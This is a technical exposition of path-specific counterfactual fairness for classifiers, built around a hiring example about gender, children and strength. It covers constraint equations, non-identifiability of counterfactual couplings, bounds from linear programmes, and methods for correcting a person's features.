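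Subtracting within each line gives x₁ − x₀ = 0.5·(y₁ − y₀) and y₁ − y₀ = 0.5·(x₁ − x₀). The women's gap is therefore a quarter of itself, so both gaps must be zero. For example, suppose the employer gives women chances of 60% and 40%. The men's equations then require 55% and 45% for men, and the women's equations in turn require 52.5% and 47.5% for women, which contradicts the original 60% and 40%.

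The criterion prohibits the classifier from using D in this example, even though half the women and half the men have children and anyone looking at the employer's file would conclude that gender has no effect on D. If D(0) = D(1) held for everyone, the classifier could use D without restriction, as long as it ignored gender. If the equality held for only 99% of people, the exact criterion would still prohibit using D, just as it does at 75%.

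Such a jump is a good reason to prefer Wu and colleagues' relaxed version, which has a tolerance τ. For a classifier that ignores gender, the unfair effect in this example is the gap between applicants with and without children, multiplied by the share of people whose D would change. With τ = 0.1, the gap can be as large as 40 percentage points if 25% of people would change, and it can be any size if only 1% would.

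A second derivation confirms the result and doesn't need a finite list of values. For people with qualification q, write f for c_θ(0, q, D(0)) and g for c_θ(1, q, D(1)), the chances each person would have under the two settings. The women's equation says that f is the average of g given D(0), so E[fg] = E[f²]. The men's equation says that g is the average of f given D(1), so E[fg] = E[g²]. Therefore

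E[(f − g)²] = E[f²] − 2·E[fg] + E[g²] = 0

and f equals g for every person, except in cases with probability zero. Without strength in the classifier, the criterion guarantees equal chances for each individual, even if the classifier is randomized.

This argument did not apply to the table of probabilities in the previous section because every man there had the same strength, so the men's equations averaged over both possible values of M(0). Under M = 3A + 0.5Q + U_M, a man's record determines M(0), so the argument applies separately at each value of M(0). The classifier can use qualification and strength, but at strengths that women could have, it cannot use the number of children or gender.

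Sometimes the round trips don't connect every value. Suppose women without children would have had none as men, while those with children would have had at least one but perhaps a different number. Then no round trip connects zero to any other number. The classifier may treat applicants with children differently from those without, but among those with children, it must not use the number they have.

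### A theorem about college admissions

Nilforoshan and colleagues reached the same kind of conclusion for admissions to a college, and stated it more starkly: under a prominent causal definition of fairness, the college must admit everyone with the same probability. The definition is path-specific fairness. In the notation used here, a decision rule satisfies it if, for every value a′ of the sensitive feature,

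E[ Y(a′ along π, own A elsewhere) | W ] = E[ Y | W ]

where W is some summary of the record. The theorem concerns the case W = X, where the condition applies to each full record. This is the criterion with the baseline from Kusner and colleagues' variant, the person's own gender, so a man's equation is c_θ(1, q, d, m) = E[ c_θ(0, q, D(0), m) ], with no average over M(0).

The theorem assumes a finite set of records, each with positive probability, and a summary Z of the record that meets two conditions:

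1. Switching the sensitive feature along the unfair pathways never changes Z.
2. For a person with any record, every record in the other group with the same Z has a positive probability of being that person's counterfactual record.

Any rule that satisfies the definition then depends on Z alone. The proof uses the argument about the highest chance. An appendix weakens condition 2 by treating the switches as steps of a Markov chain, which moves at random between records. A fair rule must give equal chances to all records within a recurrent class, a set of records that the chain keeps returning to and never leaves. Another appendix extends the result to continuous features.

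In hiring, Z consists of qualification and strength, because A → M is not an unfair pathway and strength keeps its actual value, so the theorem allows the employer to select strong and qualified applicants. The college in the example records only race and a test score that race affects, so Z is empty and the rule becomes a lottery. If the college also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, it could admit applicants by age alone.

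In this example, the unfair pathway runs from race through educational opportunities to the test score, and the direct pathway from race to the decision is allowed. Under the paper's method for computing counterfactual decisions, the rule should therefore receive the applicant's actual race, but the proof substitutes the other race. When the rule receives the actual race, the averaging connects test scores only within each race, so a lottery with better odds for one race also satisfies the definition. The definition does require equal odds for everyone when the direct pathway is also unfair, as in the hiring example.

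Condition 2 fails when the switch changes everyone's test score by the same constant. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that a rule with a separate threshold for each race then satisfies the criterion, provided the thresholds differ by that constant. This is the condition w_A + α·w_D = 0 expressed in thresholds. They consider constant shifts "the exception rather than the rule". This seems right, since being a man rather than a woman is unlikely to change everyone's number of children by the same amount.

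In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, the college could have admitted a class with both more future graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group than the lottery produced. A further theorem generalizes this result. Under mild conditions, for almost every distribution of the features and their counterfactuals, any rule that satisfies path-specific fairness has an available alternative that every decision-maker who values graduation and diversity to any degree would prefer. The theorem also covers summaries W smaller than the full record, provided W takes finitely many values. This comparison is based on consequences, so someone who thinks that applicants are owed equal treatment regardless of the consequences could accept the theorem and keep the criterion.

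### Formulas, neural networks and penalties

A classifier can therefore fail for two reasons. Its formula may be too rigid to express the solutions that exist, as when the shift depends on qualification and a logistic classifier has to ignore D. A neural network largely removes this obstacle because it can approximate almost any function of its inputs. The equations may also have only solutions that ignore the number of children, and then a larger network doesn't help, because the equations restrict the function itself.

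In the logistic case, the condition was a short equation between two weights. A neural network has thousands of weights or more, all of which affect the output at every record, and there is usually no comparable equation to solve. Training also uses only the records in the file, so a network could satisfy the equations at those records and violate them at records between them.

The usual way out is to stop requiring exact equality and make unfairness expensive. Chikahara and colleagues write the general problem as

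minimize over θ: (1/n)·Σ L_θ(x_i, y_i) + λ·G_θ(x_1, …, x_n)

The sum runs over n training examples, L_θ measures prediction error, G_θ measures unfairness, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight on unfairness. If the structural equations were known, G_θ could be the average squared difference between the two sides of each record's equation. Since they are not, most of the work in designing a method is choosing a computable G_θ.

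The relaxation can leave some of the violation in place, as a toy calculation shows. Let v = w_A + α·w_D be the violation, and suppose the prediction loss rises as (v − 6)² when v moves away from 6, the value obtained by copying the simulated managers. With the penalty λ·v², the minimum is at v = 6/(1 + λ), which is 3 for λ = 1, 0.06 for λ = 99, and never zero for finite λ. With the penalty λ·|v|, the minimum is at exactly zero once λ reaches 12. Whether training meets the criterion exactly or only approximately therefore depends on both the size of λ and the shape of the penalty.

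The minimum may also be hard to find. With a neural network, the objective is not convex, so it can have many separate low points. Chikahara and colleagues note that the standard method, stochastic gradient descent, is not guaranteed to converge for such an objective. If the network is built from smooth functions such as σ, a different algorithm is guaranteed to converge. Even then, the result may not be the best available trade-off and the remaining penalty may not be small, so an employer has to measure the unfair effects after training.

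### Slopes instead of switches

Switching between two values of a sensitive feature such as age is awkward because there are too many pairs to compare. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) replaces the switch with a derivative, the rate at which the prediction changes as age changes slightly. The derivative along a pathway is the product of the derivatives of its arrows. A predictor is fair along an unfair pathway if this product is zero everywhere.

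Edström and colleagues' condition applies to each pathway separately, whereas the criterion constrains only the pathways' combined effect. For a linear score, the derivatives along A → Y and A → D → Y are w_A and α·w_D, and their condition requires both to be zero. The solution with weights of −0.8 and 0.8 satisfies the criterion but not their condition, because the effects along its two pathways cancel.

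They add a requirement that the criterion lacks. Along the fair pathways, the prediction must change at the same rate as the average outcome in the data. For an employer who discriminates by age, this means removing the direct influence of age and giving strength exactly the influence that it had on past decisions. Their main theorem concerns an unfair direct pathway from a feature X and a fair one from a feature W. A predictor that meets both requirements exists if and only if

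∂²E[Y | direct causes of Y] / ∂w ∂x = 0

This mixed derivative measures how much the influence of W depends on X. It is nonzero if past managers gave strength more weight for older applicants than for younger ones. A fair predictor does not vary with age, so the influence of strength on its predictions cannot vary with age. That influence has to match the one in the data, so the mixed derivative must be zero. Conversely, if the mixed derivative is zero, the average outcome is the sum of a part without age and a part without strength, and fixing age at a constant in the second part gives a fair predictor.

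So a fair predictor in this sense can fail to exist, while the criterion always has solutions, though they may all be lotteries. The difference comes entirely from the requirement about fair pathways, and it also depends on the scale. If past offers followed a logistic formula in age and strength, with no interaction between the two in the score, the mixed derivative of the score would be zero, but that of the probability generally would not.

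When no fair predictor exists, Edström and colleagues seek a compromise. They first train an unconstrained neural network, then adjust it using a loss with the same form as the general objective but with two penalties. One penalizes the absolute size of the derivatives along unfair pathways, and the other penalizes the difference between the new and original derivatives along fair pathways. They tested this on simulated data, with 500 repetitions at each noise level. When the outcome was a sum of the features, strengthening both penalties together improved both kinds of fairness. When the outcome was a product of the features, which violates the theorem's condition, stronger penalties reduced the unfair derivatives but did not similarly improve fairness along the fair pathways.

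The simulation with sums also shows why fair pathways matter. Penalizing only the unfair derivative reduced the influence of the two allowed features from about 1 each to about 0.5. These features were correlated with the sensitive one, and the network used them to compensate for the sensitive feature's reduced direct influence. The criterion permits this substitution as long as the unfair pathways have no effect.

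Derivatives work less well for a feature with only two values, such as gender in the hiring example. A network's output can be flat at A = 0 and at A = 1 but rise in between, so zero derivatives at both points do not guarantee equal predictions. Edström and colleagues encountered this problem with data on COMPAS, a system that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. For race and sex, both recorded as two values, the predictor with strong penalties of both kinds gave noticeably different results when they measured derivatives than when they measured actual switches. They advise anyone who wants fairness under switches to penalize switches directly.

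## Why the conditional mean usually cannot be estimated

The women's equation in the previous section contains the average of c_θ(1, q, D(1), m) over all women with a given record. The employer owns the classifier, so it can evaluate c_θ for any inputs. But it doesn't know the distribution of D(1) among those women, that is, how many would have had no children as men, how many one, and so on.

A quantity is identifiable if one can compute it from the distribution of the observed data, given the causal graph and the stated assumptions. It is not identifiable if two structural equation models with the same graph produce the same distribution of data but different values of the quantity. Wu and colleagues point out that statistical methods such as maximum likelihood cannot distinguish such models. Collecting more records reduces sampling error, but both models would fit the data perfectly even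 with infinitely many records.

### One file, many answers

Let D be 1 for applicants with children and 0 for those without, and let the classifier use nothing else:

c_θ = 0.2 + 0.6·D

Half the women in the file have children, and so do half the men. If the noise terms are independent of gender, the women's records give the distribution of D(0) for everyone, and the men's records give the distribution of D(1). Each therefore equals 1 with probability 0.5. A coupling is a joint distribution of D(0) and D(1) that agrees with these two separate distributions. Many couplings do, and the unfair effects depend on which one is true:

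| Applicant | D(1) = D(0) | D(0), D(1) independent | D(1) = 1 − D(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with children | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Woman without children | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Man with children | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Man without children | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Population mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A woman with children has an 80% chance of an offer. If she would have had no children as a man, the switch lowers her chance to 20%, which is the effect of −0.6 in the last column. The size of each effect in this example is 0.6 times the share of people whose D would change, and that share can be anything from 0 to 1. The data and the population mean are the same whatever that share is.

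This is why Chikahara and colleagues write that estimating the conditional mean requires the joint distribution of D(0) and D(1). The problem is worse for men because the equation for men also includes the distribution of M(0) given M(1), which depends on a second unknown joint distribution.

An experiment would not solve this problem, because even if someone could assign gender by a coin flip before birth, each person would still grow up as only one of the two. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) gives an example in which the four combinations of a cause and an effect each have probability one quarter. Experiments on that system add nothing to the original data, although a non-trivial joint distribution underlies them.

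De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives a medical example. In an imaginary drug trial, the average health score is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice took a dose of 4 and scored 5, 2.8 below average. Two causal models predict the same results for every possible trial but give different scores for Alice at a dose of 6. In the first, a patient's deviation from the average is the same at every dose, so she would have scored about 6.9. In the second, the deviation changes sign above a dose of 5, so she would have scored about 12.6.

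The model in which Alice stays 2.8 below average is an additive noise model, where a variable equals a function of its direct causes plus a noise term. De Lara observes that this popular assumption fully determines the coupling, because everyone keeps their rank when the cause changes. In the hiring file, women and men have the same average D, so an additive noise model implies D(1) = D(0) and an unfair effect of zero for everyone. An employer who uses this model will find the classifier fair, but only because of the model's assumption.

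Some couplings are implausible, such as one in which every childless woman would have been a father and every mother a childless man. But common sense is not enough to determine whether 5% or 30% of people would have a different D. At 5% the effect would be 0.03, which is within Wu and colleagues' tolerance of 0.1, and at 30% it would be 0.18, which exceeds it. The statistician Philip Dawid called untestable counterfactuals "metaphysical" and wanted causal analysis to do without them. De Lara replies that concepts such as harm and individual fairness depend on them, and proposes that analysts choose a coupling openly instead of adopting whichever one the form of their equations implies. That is more honest, but an applicant could still lose a discrimination claim because of the coupling the analyst chose.

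The problem disappears for women's records if A → Y is the only unfair pathway, and for all records if the full structural equation model is known. A full model includes the equations and the distribution of the noise, which together determine every counterfactual. Schröder and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that counterfactual fairness is never identifiable when there are mediators, even if the full structural model is specified. Their claim holds if only the graph is known, except for classifiers whose output doesn't depend on the unknown attributes.

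### Classifiers that pass under every coupling

An employer who cannot learn the coupling might look for a classifier that meets the criterion whatever the coupling is. In the hiring file, write c_θ(a, d) for the chance of an offer. If D(1) = D(0), the women's equations are

c_θ(0, 0) = c_θ(1, 0) and c_θ(0, 1) = c_θ(1, 1)

If D(1) = 1 − D(0), they are

c_θ(0, 0) = c_θ(1, 1) and c_θ(0, 1) = c_θ(1, 0)

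Together these make all four chances equal, so the classifier must ignore both gender and children.

With more than two possible numbers of children, the independent coupling is enough to prove the same result. Under this coupling, a woman's own number of children carries no information about D(1). The average on the right-hand side of the women's equation is then the same for every d, so all women with the same qualification have the same chance. Men's chances are averages of women's, so men with that qualification also have the same chance. As before, if a man's record determines M(0), the argument extends to classifiers that also use strength.

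Making certain that a classifier meets the criterion therefore lowers accuracy as much as deleting A and D does. Allowing a tolerance helps only a little. For a classifier that ignores gender, the largest possible effect in the hiring file is the whole gap between applicants with and without children, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows a gap of only 10 percentage points.

### Averages over larger groups

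The population mean is easier to identify because it does not require anyone's D(0) and D(1) together. In the hiring graph, the average of Y(1‖π) is

Σ_q P(q) · Σ_d P(d | A = 1, q) · Σ_m P(m | A = 0, q) · c_θ(1, q, d, m)

To compute it, the employer takes a level of qualification, draws a number of children from the men at that level and a strength from the women at that level, and gives both to the classifier with gender set to 1. For the average of Y(0), the employer takes both attributes from women's records and sets gender to 0. Both averages use only probabilities about observed people.

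The sums are correct only under certain assumptions. Chikahara and colleagues use a set of conditions known as conditional ignorability, where ⊥ means "is independent of":

- {Y(a, d, m), D(a′), M(a″)} ⊥ A, given Q. Among equally qualified people, gender is unrelated to the children, strength and decisions they would have under any setting.
- Y(a′, d, m) ⊥ D and Y(a′, d, m) ⊥ M, given A and Q. Among equally qualified people of the same gender, neither children nor strength is related to the decision they would receive at fixed inputs.

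They add an overlap condition, P(A = a | q, d, m) > 0, which requires both women and men at every combination of the other features. Without it, the usual weighting estimators divide by zero. For the sums above, it is enough to have women and men at every level of qualification, because the employer can evaluate c_θ at any input.

The conditions on Y hold automatically for a trained classifier, because once its inputs are fixed, the only randomness is its own. But the first sum also requires D(1) and M(0) to be independent given Q, which the listed conditions do not guarantee. The hiring graph implies this independence if the noise terms U_D and U_M are independent.

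Leaving out the outer sum over q gives the mean unfair effect among people with one level of qualification. This is why conditioning only on features unaffected by A is easier. A woman's qualification would be the same if she were a man, so data on men with that qualification show what her number of children might have been. Conditioning on her recorded number of children is harder because it is evidence about the noise term that would also have determined D(1), and data on men cannot show how her recorded number relates to D(1).

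### A mediator on both kinds of pathway

In some graphs, even the population mean is not identifiable. For example, raising children can affect a person's strength, which adds an arrow from D to M. The employer still regards A → D → Y as unfair but accepts A → D → M → Y, because that pathway runs through strength. The potential outcome Y(1‖π) now requires D(1) as an input to the classifier and D(0) as an input to the equation for M, for the same person, so the average again depends on the coupling between D(1) and D(0).

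For example, suppose half of all people have children under either setting of gender, and women are strong exactly when they have no children. The classifier accepts strong applicants who have children. With A set to 0 everywhere, nobody qualifies. After the switch, people qualify if D(0) = 0 and D(1) = 1. If D(1) = D(0), nobody meets this condition and the mean unfair effect is 0, but if D(1) = 1 − D(0), half the population meets it and the mean unfair effect is 0.5.

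Avin, Shpitser and Pearl called such a mediator a recanting witness, after a witness who tells two stories. It lies on an unfair pathway but also has a route to the decision that is not in π. If there is a recanting witness, the average of Y(1‖π) is not identifiable without further assumptions. The employer could avoid this problem by also declaring A → D → M → Y unfair, since only D(1) would then enter Y(1‖π). But making the average identifiable is a bad reason to call a pathway unfair.

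### Causes missing from the file

Unobserved common causes are a separate obstacle. For example, age affects both the number of children and strength. If the employer has not recorded age, U_D and U_M are no longer independent, and the sum for the average of Y(1‖π) is wrong. Women's records show how D(0) and M(0) vary together, and men's records show how D(1) and M(1) do, but no record contains both D(1) and M(0).

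As an extreme example, suppose a hidden cause divides both women and men into two equal groups, one strong and childless, the other weak with children. A classifier accepts applicants who are strong and childless. If the switch would change nobody's D, it makes no difference to the decisions. If it would change everyone's D, the strong applicants would have children and the weak ones would be childless, so everyone would be rejected. The mean unfair effect is 0 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, although the data are the same. *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for two mediators that share a hidden cause, where the formula requires one mediator under A = 0 and the other under A = 1.

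Chiappa and Gillam acknowledge that an unobserved common cause can make an effect non-identifiable, but suggest that one could learn the missing distributions by fitting a latent-variable model to the data. This would produce an estimate, but Wu and colleagues' point about maximum likelihood applies here too. Models that produce the same data fit it equally well, so the data cannot determine which one is correct. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023) also distinguishes identifying a quantity from merely obtaining an estimate that may not match the true value.

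### Bounds from a linear programme

Many models fit the data, but together they may still rule out some effects. Wu and colleagues search all these models for the smallest and largest effect.

The noise term U_D could have infinitely many values, but for a person's D only its consequences matter. If D has two values and gender is its only cause, there are four types of people:

| Type | D(0) | D(1) | Share |
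|---|---|---|---|
| Never has children | 0 | 0 | r₀₀ |
| Has children only as a man | 0 | 1 | r₀₁ |
| Has children only as a woman | 1 | 0 | r₁₀ |
| Always has children | 1 | 1 | r₁₁ |

Wu and colleagues call the variable that records a person's type a response-function variable, because each type is a function from the causes of D to the value of D. This variable replaces the unknown equation and noise with four unknown numbers, the share of people of each type.

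The observed probabilities then become linear constraints on the shares. If half the women and 90% of the men have children,

r₁₀ + r₁₁ = 0.5 and r₀₁ + r₁₁ = 0.9

and the four shares are at least zero and add up to 1. The unfair effect is also linear in the shares. With c_θ = 0.2 + 0.6·D, it is −0.6·r₁₀/0.5 for a woman with children and +0.6·r₀₁/0.5 for a woman without. Minimizing and maximizing a linear expression under linear constraints is a linear programme, a standard problem that software solves routinely.

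This one can be solved by hand. Only 10% of people would have no children as men, so r₁₀ is at most 0.1, and the effect lies between −0.12 and 0 for women with children and between 0.48 and 0.6 for women without. When half the men had children, these intervals were −0.6 to 0 and 0 to 0.6. The bounds are the tightest possible because each end corresponds to a model that fits the data exactly.

With a tolerance τ, there are three possible verdicts:

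- If both bounds lie strictly between −τ and τ, the classifier is fair at this record.
- If the whole interval lies above τ or below −τ, it is unfair.
- Otherwise, the data cannot decide.

At τ = 0.1, the example classifier is unfair to women without children, and its fairness to women with children is undecided.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on artificial models with known effects. With a hidden common cause that had 100 possible values, the bounds for the first combination of features were −0.4548 and 0.5452, around a true path-specific effect of 0.1507. The intervals for all four combinations had a width of exactly 1, the same as with no information about the switched decision, and every verdict was "undecided". If a person's actual chance is 45.48% and the switched chance could be anything from 0% to 100%, the effect must lie between −0.4548 and 0.5452. An employer auditing its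 own classifier could get tighter bounds by adding its known decision rule, c_θ, to the constraints, whereas this programme infers the rule from data.

The results were better when all the noise terms were independent. These are for the effect along all pathways combined, given all features:

| Combination | True effect | Bounds | Verdict at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3438 | 0.0878 to 0.5049 | Undecided |
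| 2 | −0.0557 | −0.0783 to −0.0212 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.2318 | 0.1282 to 0.2847 | Unfair |
| 4 | 0.0800 | 0.0110 to 0.1499 | Undecided |

For combination 2, an earlier method by three of the same researchers had given bounds of −0.4383 and −0.0212, which leave the question open. In the same artificial model, a population-level effect that was not identifiable had bounds of 0.1772 and 0.1836 around a true value of 0.1793. Non-identifiability can therefore be a serious problem or hardly matter, and one has to compute the bounds to find out which. In the Adult income data set, the researchers divided people into eight groups by age, education and marital status. With the same tolerance, the bounds show unfairness in four groups and fairness in one, and leave three undecided.

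The method's main practical limitation is the number of types it requires. A variable has as many types as its number of possible values raised to the power of the number of combinations of its causes. With six possible numbers of children, two genders and five levels of qualification, the number of children, D, has 6¹⁰ types, about 60 million. Strength, M, with ten levels, has 10¹⁰. If a hidden cause links the two, the programme has one unknown share for every pair of types, roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ in total. Wu and colleagues note that only the variables responsible for the non-identifiability need types. In the hiring example, the employer can also treat each level of qualification separately, since the switch never changes it. Each level then has only 36 types for D and 100 for M.

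Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, replace the linear programme with random sampling. Their algorithm repeatedly draws a causal model that is consistent with the data, computes the effect in it, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. They applied it to COMPAS scores, counting a score above 5 out of 10 as high. For women, the effect of being a man instead, along all pathways, had these intervals:

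| Charge | Two or fewer prior offences | More than two |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 0.08 to 0.47 | −0.36 to 0.07 |
| Felony | −0.06 to 0.31 | −0.41 to −0.02 |

Two of the four intervals exclude zero and so indicate the direction of the effect, but at a tolerance of 0.1, all four cases would be undecided. The 95% also needs careful interpretation, because data cannot distinguish between models that fit equally well. The distribution of results between the outer bounds therefore depends on the prior probabilities that Rho and colleagues gave the models.

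### Training when a hidden cause may exist

Wu and colleagues measure unfairness but do not train a classifier. As future work, they suggest adjusting a classifier's outputs to reduce both the upper bound and the prediction error. In the hiring example, requiring a worst case of exactly zero would again mean ignoring A and D, so such a method needs either a tolerance or some limit on which models to consider.

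Schröder and colleagues limit the models by assuming a maximum strength for hidden causes. Their parameter Γ is 1 when there is no hidden confounding and grows with the amount they allow. If Γ = 2 and women and men are equally common, each value of the hidden cause can be at most a third more or less common among women than among all applicants with the same observed confounders.

This limit gives bounds on three effects: the direct effect of the sensitive attribute, its indirect effect through mediators, and the spurious association due to common causes. The derivation first rewrites each effect in terms of quantities that involve only one setting of the sensitive attribute at a time, then shifts the probabilities of the mediator's values as far up or down as Γ permits. During training, a neural network minimizes its prediction error while keeping the worst-case size of each effect below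 a chosen threshold. Someone who doesn't know the right Γ can increase it until the interval between an effect's bounds includes zero, which shows how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the apparent unfairness.

The tests used simulated data sets of 20,000 records, with hidden causes at four levels. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results below are for a level 2 hidden cause of both the sensitive attribute and the outcome.

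| Model | Direct effect, bounds | Indirect effect, bounds | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | 0.82 |
| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.76 |

Level 2, where the trade looks good, is the level at which the worst-case model lost the least accuracy. Its AUC was 0.52 at level 3 and 0.58 at level 4, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for the model that assumed nothing was hidden. Both of the worst-case model's AUCs are close to 0.5, the value for random guessing, which leaves little room for its predictions to be unfair.

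Schröder and colleagues also used data from a US survey of inmates to predict prison sentences for drug offenders, with race as the sensitive attribute and criminal history as a mediator. The unconstrained model tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the worst-case model, trained with Γ = 2, predicted similar lengths for both groups. The true effects are unknown, so the comparison cannot confirm that the worst-case model is fair.

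This framework averages effects over groups rather than over people with the same full record, so it does not solve the coupling problem. When Γ is 1, the bounds on those effects collapse to a single number, but the conditional mean in the hiring file would still range from −0.6 to 0 for women with children. The derivation also assumes that no two mediators share a hidden cause, so it doesn't cover cases where unrecorded age affects both children and strength.

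### Records that nobody shares

Even an employer who knew the coupling would have to estimate the probabilities in the equations from a limited number of applicants. With 600 possible records and 6,000 applicants, each record has ten applicants on average, but many will have none. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million possible records, and measuring strength on a continuous scale makes almost every record unique.

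Researchers often respond by making the features coarser. Wu and colleagues reduced seven attributes of the Adult data to two values each, which allows at most 128 combinations for about 65,000 people. Rho and colleagues recorded only whether a defendant had more than two prior offences, but their sampling for the effect of age still failed to converge for defendants with two or fewer.

Coarser records also weaken the criterion. If a woman with three prior offences and a woman with thirty have the same record, a positive effect for one can cancel a negative effect for the other. The employer can instead keep the detailed features and fit a statistical model that pools data from similar people, for instance by assuming the distribution of D changes smoothly with qualification. It can check that assumption on applicants left out of the fitting, which it cannot do for an assumption about the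 coupling.

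## Correcting a person's features or prediction

An employer can also train the classifier on past decisions without any fairness constraint, then correct its inputs. Before scoring a man, the employer changes his gender to 0 and replaces his number of children with D(0), the number he would have had as a woman. Chiappa and Gillam developed this method, PSCF, named after path-specific counterfactual fairness. The data don't contain D(0) for any man, so PSCF computes it from assumed equations, and the corrected decisions are only as fair as those equations are accurate.

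### One applicant, step by step

Chiappa and Gillam explain the method on a linear model. It has the same shape as the hiring graph with one more arrow, from the number of children D to strength M. In hiring terms, with invented coefficients, the model is

D = A + 0.5Q + U_D

M = 3A + 0.5Q − 0.5D + U_M

Y = 2A + Q − D + M + U_Y

Here Y is a numerical score, and the noise terms have mean zero. The unfair pathways are A → Y and every pathway that begins with A → D, including A → D → M → Y. The pathway A → M → Y is fair.

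Take a man with Q = 2, three children and a strength of 4. Without correction, his predicted score is 2 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 5. PSCF proceeds as follows:

1. Solve the equations for his noise terms. This gives U_D = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and U_M = 4 − 3 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5.
2. Set A to 0 in the equations for D and Y, where it acts along unfair pathways. Leave it at 1 in the equation for M.
3. Recompute the mediators with the same noise. He now has 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 children and a strength of 3 + 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 4.5.
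4. Predict the score from the corrected values, which gives 0 + 2 − 2 + 4.5 = 4.5.

After the correction, he loses half a point overall. He loses two points for being a man, regains one for having one child fewer, and another half because children reduce strength in this model. A woman's record needs no correction because A = 0 is the baseline. Kusner and colleagues use the same three-step calculation for counterfactuals, but they replace A everywhere, whereas PSCF replaces it only in selected equations.

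In a linear model, the unfair effect is the same for everyone. It is found by multiplying the coefficients along each unfair pathway and adding the products, which gives 2 + 1·(−1 − 0.5·1) = 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from each man's predicted score therefore gives the same result as the four steps.

Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, note that the shortcut fails in non-linear models. For a classifier that copies Chikahara and colleagues' simulated managers, the correction lowers each man's score by 6, five points for gender and one for the extra child. The chance of an offer falls from 95% to 5% for a man with a score of 3, and from nearly 100% to 95% for a man with a score of 9. Because the first drop is about 90 percentage points and the second about 5, subtracting the same number from everyone's chance can't reproduce the correction.

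For larger graphs, Nilforoshan and colleagues describe the recomputation as two passes through the equations with the same noise. The first pass computes every variable under one value of A. The second recomputes them under the other value, using new inputs along the chosen pathways and first-pass inputs along all others.

The same reasoning applies to past decisions. Chiappa and Isaac consider a rejected woman who wants to know whether a college would have admitted her had she been a man along the direct pathway. Her actual outcome is further evidence because it reveals her U_Y. With the coefficients above, a woman who scored 4.2 would have scored 6.2.

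### When the correction meets the criterion

The original hiring graph has no arrow from D to M, so strength needs no correction, and the corrected classifier gives every applicant the chance c_θ(0, Q, D(0), M). Switching gender along the unfair pathways changes D(0) to D(1), but the correction changes it back to D(0). Both potential outcomes therefore have the chance c_θ(0, Q, D(0), M(0)), and each person's expected unfair effect is zero. This is more than the criterion requires, because the criterion allows effects to cancel among people with the same record.

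For the classifier that copies the simulated managers, correcting the inputs has the same result as constraining the parameters so that the gender weight changes from 5 to −1.

The argument works only if a man's record determines D(0). An additive noise model guarantees this:

D = f(A, Q) + U_D, with U_D independent of A and Q

The function f need not be linear. Subtracting f(1, Q) from a man's number of children leaves his noise, and adding f(0, Q) gives

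D(0) = D − f(1, Q) + f(0, Q)

The employer can estimate the two values of f by averaging D among men and among women at each level of qualification. If the averages at one level are 2.4 children for men and 1.8 for women, the correction subtracts 0.6 from the number of children of every man at that level, including men who have none. So the model can't be exactly right for a count. It is more plausible for a continuous feature such as strength, and the employer can partly check it. The model requires the noise to have the same distribution for women and men, so it is wrong if men's strengths vary more than women's at the same level of qualification.

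Many equations don't determine D(0) from a person's record. Chiappa and Isaac therefore draw many noise values that fit the record, compute a corrected feature from each, and average the predictions. This can fail the criterion even when the equations are right. In the earlier example where D(0) = D(1) for 75% of people, suppose the unconstrained classifier gives women without children a 60% chance and women with children 40%. Averaging then gives men without children 55% and men with children 45%, which makes the conditional mean unfair effect zero for men but not for women. For a woman without children, it is 52.5% − 60% = −7.5 percentage points. The correction doesn't change women's predictions, so nothing ensures that their mean effect is zero.

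### When the equations are wrong

Suppose half the women and half the men are highly qualified. As women, people at either level would have one child on average. As men, highly qualified people would have two more children each, and everyone else would have the same number. An employer fits the equation D = b + αA + γQ + U_D, which has no term for the combination of gender and qualification. With equal numbers of women and men, the best fit has α = 1:

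| Group | True average of D | Fitted average | Error in noise estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, ordinary qualification | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Women, high qualification | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Men, ordinary qualification | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Men, high qualification | 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

The noise estimates include whatever the equation leaves out, so they depend on gender at each level of qualification. PSCF subtracts one from every man's number of children. It should have subtracted two for highly qualified men, so their corrected number still includes a child that they have only because they are men. For the other men, it removes a child that they would have had anyway.

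Chiappa and Gillam demonstrated this problem by adding a non-linear term, which their fitted model could not express, to the true equation. Their remedy splits the noise into two parts, a latent variable H and a remainder. Training encourages H to have the same distribution for both values of A, and the correction uses only H. Introducing H is not enough by itself, because when they fitted the model without encouraging independence, H absorbed the missing term just as the noise estimate had.

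The full method replaces the linear equations with neural networks, which makes the exact distribution of H given a record too hard to compute, so a second network approximates it. This network takes the record, without the decision, and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian for H. The networks are trained together by maximizing a lower bound on the likelihood of the data, as in a variational autoencoder. To score a man, the method draws several hundred values of H from his Gaussian, recomputes his features from each with A set to 0 along the unfair pathways, and averages the predictions.

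Independence from A comes from subtracting a penalty from the training objective:

β · [ average k(h, h′) over pairs of women + average k(h, h′) over pairs of men − 2 · average k(h, h′) over mixed pairs ]

The function k measures how close two values of H are. If women's and men's values have the same distribution, pairs of one woman and one man are as close on average as same-sex pairs, and the bracket is near zero. The weight β sets how much the bracket counts relative to fitting the data.

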